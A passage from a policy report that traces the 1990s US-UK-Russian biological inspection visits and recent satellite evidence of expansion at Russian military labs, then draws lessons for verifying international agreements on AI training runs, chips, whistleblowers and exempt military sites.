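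Kelly concedes that reciprocity kept the process going. Facility directors in Russia were more likely to accept foreign visitors if their own side could make visits too. But reciprocity also moved attention away from Russia, the only one of the three countries with a recent illegal programme to explain, and antagonised the American drug industry. Kelly counts the reaction of Pfizer, and later of the industry's trade association, among the reasons the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the BWC in July 2001.

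*Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), by the American research centre CSIS and a group of biopharmaceutical experts, describes earlier groups of industry experts who disputed the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade secrets.

### From the 1994 talks to the unanswered letter

After the visits, the negotiators turned to the past programmes and to access to military sites. Russia's failure to give a full account in London and Moscow weakened Western confidence, and the talks about access turned into haggling. David Franz, an American army scientist who took part, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that at a session in Moscow in 1994 the diplomats argued over how many laboratories each side could visit, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up.

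During that session, Franz's chief negotiator sent him and a Russian colonel into another room to settle a disputed passage because it was "only science". They finished in about twenty minutes. Franz came to think that the Western side had tried too hard to force an admission and should have sent more scientists. More scientists might have improved the atmosphere and the drafting, but it is less clear that they would have secured access to a military site, since the Russian scientists could not grant it on their own authority.

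Kelly and the British government describe the process differently. Kelly writes that six working groups were planned and that one on visits negotiated the 1993 agreement on commercial secrets. The minister's 1999 answer mentions only one group, which met twice. The minister also dated the Moscow meeting to September 1994, while Kelly dates it to 11 and 12 October, and Franz also remembered October. Kelly is probably right about the date. Both accounts give the same number of visits, and neither suggests that much else in the joint statement was carried out.

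The best chance of access came in May 1995, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that visits to military biological sites would begin on 1 August. A White House briefing in the American Presidency Project, an online archive, mentions a work plan for completing the procedures. Leitenberg reports that no visit had taken place a year later. The chief diplomats met in London in October 1995 but made no progress on access. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

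Most of the blame belongs to Moscow, which kept the military sites closed from the first visits to the last letter, even after its president had agreed to a date. Leitenberg interviewed officials involved in the process, who gave several explanations for this. One American said that "it was easier for them to keep going than to change". Leitenberg thought inertia was too weak to explain twenty years of treaty-breaking. Another explanation was that Soviet intelligence had apparently never believed that Nixon closed the American programme.

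Western governments let Russia refuse with few consequences. Kelly describes a "lack of collective resolve" and says that other business with Russia, which was more likely to succeed, took priority over the biological question. Even if Primakov's letter offered nothing new, a reply would have kept the May 1995 promise under discussion and made Russia explain the delay.

Leitenberg has since accused the West of an earlier mistake. In The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprint of an investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he says that the visitors could have chosen the three military institutes but preferred four Biopreparat laboratories because Pasechnik had told them where to look. Kelly's account suggests that they had less choice, since he says that Gorbachev's invitation covered Biopreparat sites. If the military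 institutes were on offer in 1991, the visitors missed an important chance to inspect them.

Kelly nevertheless called the process a significant achievement. The teams confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they visited and gathered evidence of violations between 1975 and 1991. Some dismantling followed at Obolensk, and the sites at Berdsk and Omutninsk were put to other uses. Kelly also credited the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission, but Yeltsin made it months before the joint statement, so only the pressure and visits of 1990 and 1991 could have influenced him.

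It is also hard to credit the visits with the physical changes. Kelly says that the visits' role is unclear and that Obolensk had converted for economic reasons. The visits were not a fully independent test of the defectors' claims, because the teams used defectors' reports and satellite images to choose sites and to judge what they found. Kelly admits that this affected the conclusions. Western experts who had seen the same evidence still disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

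### Sergiev Posad from above

The Ministry of Defence's three institutes remain closed. The Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка*, an investigation by a Russian outlet, counted at least 102 researchers at the Yekaterinburg site, which is behind a concrete fence and an armed checkpoint. Sergiev Posad has attracted more attention because of recent building work. The Soviet Union's first smallpox weapon came from there, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ignoring the real biowarfare threat*.

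In October 2024 The Washington Post published an analysis of satellite images of the site, known as Sergiev Posad-6. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* reports that the Post found ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres). Construction began around May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

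Specialists who examined the images thought some of the buildings were laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad* lists their reasons. Four buildings had unusually large amounts of air-handling equipment, and a tunnel linked the laboratory to what looked like a separate power plant. Pictures taken before one building had a roof showed that its interior was divided into compartments.

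The evidence for high containment is fairly strong, since several features indicate it and film from the ground supports it. RFE/RL studied official footage of a January 2024 visit by Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister. The footage showed an airlock and a large tank of a kind that high-containment laboratories use to treat waste water. The Defence Ministry had removed the sound from that part of the video.

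None of this shows what the laboratories are for. Air handling, airlocks and waste treatment keep germs inside a building, and staff need that protection whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* also notes that the two kinds of laboratory may look identical. Officials told The Washington Post that the images could not establish whether Russia planned weapons work. Satellite images cannot show the quantities and intentions that matter under Article I.

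Russia says the work is defensive. The institute's head, Sergei Borisevich, announced the new "research cluster" in the Defence Ministry's newspaper in April 2024 and said it would help the country respond faster to biological threats. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who investigated Soviet sites in the 1990s, suspects the publicity was a veiled threat. It could equally have been ordinary boasting about a large building project, and the images don't show which.

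Using purchasing records, RFE/RL found that the institute spent more on laboratory equipment in the last three months of 2021 than in the previous five years combined. Planning for the expansion had therefore probably begun before the invasion, although excavation started after it. Russia classified military purchasing data from 2022, so this source is no longer available.

RFE/RL also found papers and patents by the institute's staff on airborne forms of pathogens. Two biologists told RFE/RL that they saw no civilian need for such work, but the institute is military, and an army that expects a biological attack would also study how germs travel through the air. Weber says American intelligence has much better evidence of offensive work, but outsiders cannot examine that evidence.

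Images can be more useful for checking what a government has declared. NTI argues that Borisevich's description of the site contradicts Russia's yearly statement that it has "nothing new to declare". A declaration that omits a major new biodefence laboratory is incomplete even if all the research there is lawful.

American analysts faced similar uncertainty during the Cold War over the test island in the Aral Sea. The CIA's declassified article *Enigma of Soviet BW* says that photographs and other intelligence "seemed for a time" to provide hard evidence of a test range. Yevstigneyev's later remarks about testing munitions there confirm that the suspicion was correct, but the analysts needed people from inside the programme to explain what they had seen.

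### The closed island

On 3 September 2026 RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* described another site, on an island in a reservoir north-west of Moscow. The Soviet authorities set up a base there in 1938 for experiments on livestock diseases. A civilian body, the Federal Medical-Biological Agency, took over the island in 2021 and now runs it as the Centre for Experimental Physiology. According to ta3's *Tajomné laboratórium na izolovanom ostrove a expert na smrtiace vírusy* (2026), images from July 2026 show a large building intended as a laboratory, staff housing and a helicopter pad.

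The backgrounds of the centre's leaders are more telling. Its director, Vladimir Maksimov, used to run the military virology centre at Sergiev Posad and published research on Ebola and Marburg viruses, according to a summary of the investigation by the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe (2026). His deputy formerly headed the military institute at Kirov. Leitenberg considers these appointments a strong argument that the centre may extend the work of the army's biologists.

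The centre's links to retired military scientists are suggestive, but the scientists may have simply needed work, and a civilian health agency might well want their expertise. Job advertisements show that the centre experiments on animals, which is unsurprising given its history. No outsider has established the laboratory's containment level, so the physical evidence is weaker than at Sergiev Posad.

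Ukraine's military intelligence service went further on 21 August and said the centre experiments with dangerous viruses for the Russian armed forces. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in making this claim. Russia denies it, and ta3 says nobody can independently verify it. Euromaidan Press reports that the surrounding waters have been closed to boats and swimmers since 2023, officially because they are a protected natural area.

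Under the 1992 joint statement, a centre belonging to a civilian agency would presumably have counted as non-military, and the Americans and the British could have asked to visit it at any time.

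## What the case implies for agreements on AI

The 1992 joint statement gave visitors free access to civilian sites and left military ones for later. An agreement on advanced AI would probably raise the same problem of access to military sites, because armed forces use AI too and won't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Most proposals focus on training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a new model. Under these proposals, governments would declare their chips and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations.

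### How writers on AI use the case

Writers on AI agreements usually mention the Soviet programme only briefly. Finke (2026) mentions Yeltsin in one sentence of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, as an example of a BWC party admitting a violation. Finke examines how states leave or relax agreements, and notes that the BWC allows withdrawal on three months' notice, which no state has ever given. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn but chose to cheat in secret, so a good exit clause may not be enough to get violators to withdraw openly.

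Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) make more of the case in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They compare five security agreements and conclude that the BWC failed to detect the Soviet programme because it had no verification and relied on self-reporting. They also repeat the claim about biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, which Leitenberg disputes. Their explanation of the failure is correct but incomplete, because their account ends with the defectors and omits the visits that followed. Those visits complicate their main lesson, that AI agreements need robust verification, because Russia accepted inspections after 1992 and still never fully disclosed the programme.

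*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group organised. It wrongly lists the BWC among treaties with third-party verification. The mistake matters more here because the BWC's own confidence-building measures are perhaps the closest precedent for the voluntary reports on AI models that the workshop recommended.

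The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories, cites the BWC as proof that "cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility". It doesn't mention that one of the treaty's founding members was breaking it, though it calls for strong verification in any AI treaty.

Few of these writers discuss the military sites that Russia kept closed. Finke does not, and neither do Wasil and colleagues. The comparisons below between AI proposals and the trilateral process are therefore this report's own inferences from the history and should not be attributed to the writers on AI.

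### Declarations and chip counts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists, either in hidden data centres or during unexplained hours at known ones.

The visitors to Russia never got far with the second task, but it looks more manageable for AI because inspectors can count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025).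 The supply chain for such chips is concentrated, so inspectors could compare a government's declaration with records of what the factories made and sold. Inspectors can't make the same check for microbes, because a laboratory can grow new stock from a small sample.

The count would be least reliable for chips that buyers acquired before it began. Scher and colleagues propose finding these chips by combining supply records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites). Western agencies used some of the same methods on the Soviet programme, with mixed results.

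The form also has to cover the right activities. An AI declaration that covered only training would omit how a government used the finished models, much as Form F omits weapons factories.

Declarations can mislead about results as well. Smithson (2025) reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that Russia said in its 1992 declaration that the old programme had never achieved anything of military significance. Shoker and colleagues see a similar problem with published reports on AI models, because rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

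Many BWC members also keep their returns from the public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* reports that 74 of the 113 states that submitted returns restricted them. The article is about an American proposal to use AI to help check compliance with the BWC. It warns that a system working from public data would examine the open states too closely and miss most of the others. An AI agreement that made publication optional would also give governments a reason to disclose little, because those that published more would face more scrutiny.

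### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is easier to find than a weapons laboratory. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible. By contrast, Smithson writes that, apart from some bunkers, the buildings at Stepnogorsk gave no outward sign of the huge factories inside.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. An image cannot show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as the images of Sergiev Posad cannot distinguish vaccine research from weapons work. Inspectors might still learn more from a computer than from a laboratory. If the operator keeps records of a computation, inspectors could rerun a sample of it on trusted machines and check whether the result matches the declaration, which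 they could not do with a fermenter that staff had emptied and cleaned.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a more pessimistic comparison, with nuclear treaties. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and research into the inner workings of models is too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for rules about how a model will behave, but less so for limits on computing, since the number of chips and the power they draw are physical quantities.

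Limits on computing have a different weakness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms make models trained at a given scale more capable every year, so a lawful training run might eventually produce the kind of system their treaty is supposed to prevent. They would therefore also restrict some research, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. These restrictions resemble biological arms control much more closely than limits on computing do, because a few people can work on an algorithm in an ordinary office.

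### Trade secrets

The visits to Pfizer helped turn the American drug industry against biological inspections, and AI companies have at least as much to lose from inspections. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, because a thief who copied them would have the finished product.

Baker and colleagues propose to protect such secrets by using devices for much of the checking. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, and taps could intercept the data passing between chips. Machines vetted by both sides would then analyse the data confidentially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another option, in which an AI system examines the confidential material and reports only a conclusion that reveals no secrets. The paper rates this option as moderately feasible and estimates that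 it would take one to four years to be ready.

If such devices worked, inspectors would depend less on the host's word. Having to depend on it was one of the main difficulties with managed access in Russia. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the chip and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress. The devices would also have to be inside the data centre, so they would not help with a site the host refused to open.

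### Whistleblowers

For the next few years, inspectors would have to depend largely on what people tell them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as highly feasible in under a year. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and set up reporting channels that could withstand state surveillance. Inspectors would interview staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

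A whistleblower programme that takes a year to set up may take much longer to produce a report. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the BWC took effect, although tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet weapons programme. Smithson's account helps explain the delay. Many scientists objected to the work but feared extreme consequences if they quit, and no newspaper would have printed their story. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing is, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

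Engineers in open societies can talk to journalists and change employers more easily than those in closed ones. Whistleblowers would therefore probably expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one, and American negotiators might object to this. An agreement could reduce the imbalance by forbidding members to punish anyone for talking to inspectors. Russia's law against disclosing the old Soviet programme would have violated such a rule.

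### Exempt sites

Negotiators have often left the activities that are hardest to verify out of agreements. The 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification, as War on the Rocks recounts. In 2001 an American ambassador objected to the draft inspection agreement for the BWC because a violator could still hide work "in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues).

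An AI agreement could create such facilities in at least two ways. It might exempt classified military data centres, or it might apply only to models that a company releases and miss those it keeps for its own use. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring every large concentration of chips to be in a monitored facility, but governments might not agree to that for their armed forces.

A hypothetical example shows how much an exemption can weaken inspections. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a country is violating an AI agreement. If it is, there is an 80% chance the violation is at an exempt military site and a 20% chance it is at an open one. Inspectors catch 90% of violations at open sites and never raise a false alarm.

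Among 1,000 countries in this position, 300 would be violators, 240 of them at exempt sites and 60 at open ones. Inspectors would catch 54 of the 60. That would leave 946 countries with clean inspections, and 246 of them, or 26%, would be violators, only slightly below the original estimate of 30%. If the inspectors could go everywhere and were equally good everywhere, they would catch 270 of the 300 violators. Only 30 of the remaining 730 countries, or about 4%, would be violators.

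| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of exposing a violation that exists | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Military sites exempt | 18% | 26.0% |
| Military sites exempt, perfect inspectors elsewhere | 20% | 25.5% |
| Military sites exempt, plus whistleblowers | 43% | 19.7% |
| No exemption | 90% | 4.1% |

In the second row, better inspection technology appears to be of little use while the exemption remains. The third row adds a 30% chance that a whistleblower exposes the violation, wherever it is and whatever the inspectors find. Even this fairly unreliable source helps more than perfect inspection of the open sites, because a whistleblower can also expose violations at the exempt ones.

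The estimate depends heavily on the 80% figure. If violations were as likely at open sites as at exempt ones, a clean result would lower the estimate to about 19%. But a government that knows which sites are exempt will presumably put its violations there, so the true figure could easily be above 80%. The 4% is probably too optimistic, since a violator who lost the exemption might build a hidden site instead.

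### Is partial access better than none?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a good reason to accept partial access: all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will.

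The visits to Russia also produced evidence of past violations. A government that refused to visit unless it could inspect military sites would not have obtained that evidence. In the invented example, partial inspections still have about a one in twenty chance of finding a violation. Inspections that exempt some sites may also make cheating harder if those sites are too small for the prohibited work.

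But weak systems don't always grow, and the one in Russia shrank. Baker's own history suggests that it may take a scandal to strengthen inspections. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and this failure persuaded governments to look for undeclared ones.

Inspectors may learn less than the example assumes, even at the open sites. Smithson writes that the Soviet leadership planned to invite the Americans and the British only to sites that staff had carefully scrubbed, and that Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume after the visits. If inspectors find nothing under those conditions, that is weak evidence about what happens there afterwards. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which would make it much harder to pause prohibited work just for a visit.

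On balance, partial access seems worth having, provided that governments give less in return for it than for full access. A state that opens only its civilian data centres gives much less reassurance than one that opens everything, so it should get, for example, less access to advanced chips. The agreement should also specify what happens when a state refuses an inspection, since Russia faced few consequences for missing the date its own president had accepted for visits to military sites. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation in its own right.

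### Iraq under compulsory inspection

Inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to enforce it. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons before the inspectors arrived and disguised its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a pesticide and animal feed factory. The head of the biological research team made her scientists sign a document saying they would be executed if they talked.

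Smithson reports that some inspectors recognised from the first biological inspection that Iraq was lying. They kept returning, and by 1995 they had enough evidence to force Iraq to admit producing biological agents. They later destroyed Al Hakam. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had directed the programme, defected to Jordan with further secrets, so even this inquiry benefited from a defector.

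Smithson argues that UNSCOM's work in Iraq disproved the common belief that biological inspections cannot work. The Iraqi case shows that inspectors can expose a cover story at a dual-use plant if the host cannot keep them out. It is less useful as a model for dealing with a great power, because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and its programme employed roughly 500 people, compared with about 65,000 in the Soviet one. Even so, inspectors needed four years to get Iraq to admit to the programme.

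Nobody could impose such inspections on the United States or China, so both would have to accept them in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, its members cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notice. But the treaty's effect depends heavily on enforcement. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russian vetoes in the Security Council helped shield it from the consequences.

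### Promises made so far

Finke notes that international efforts to limit AI development are still at a very early stage. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, leading AI companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies still define dangerous capabilities in different ways, and a voluntary pledge gives a foreign government no right to check anything.

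The campaign also notes that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at a 2026 summit. Outsiders would find the nuclear promise very hard to check because it concerns software inside some of each country's most secret military sites.
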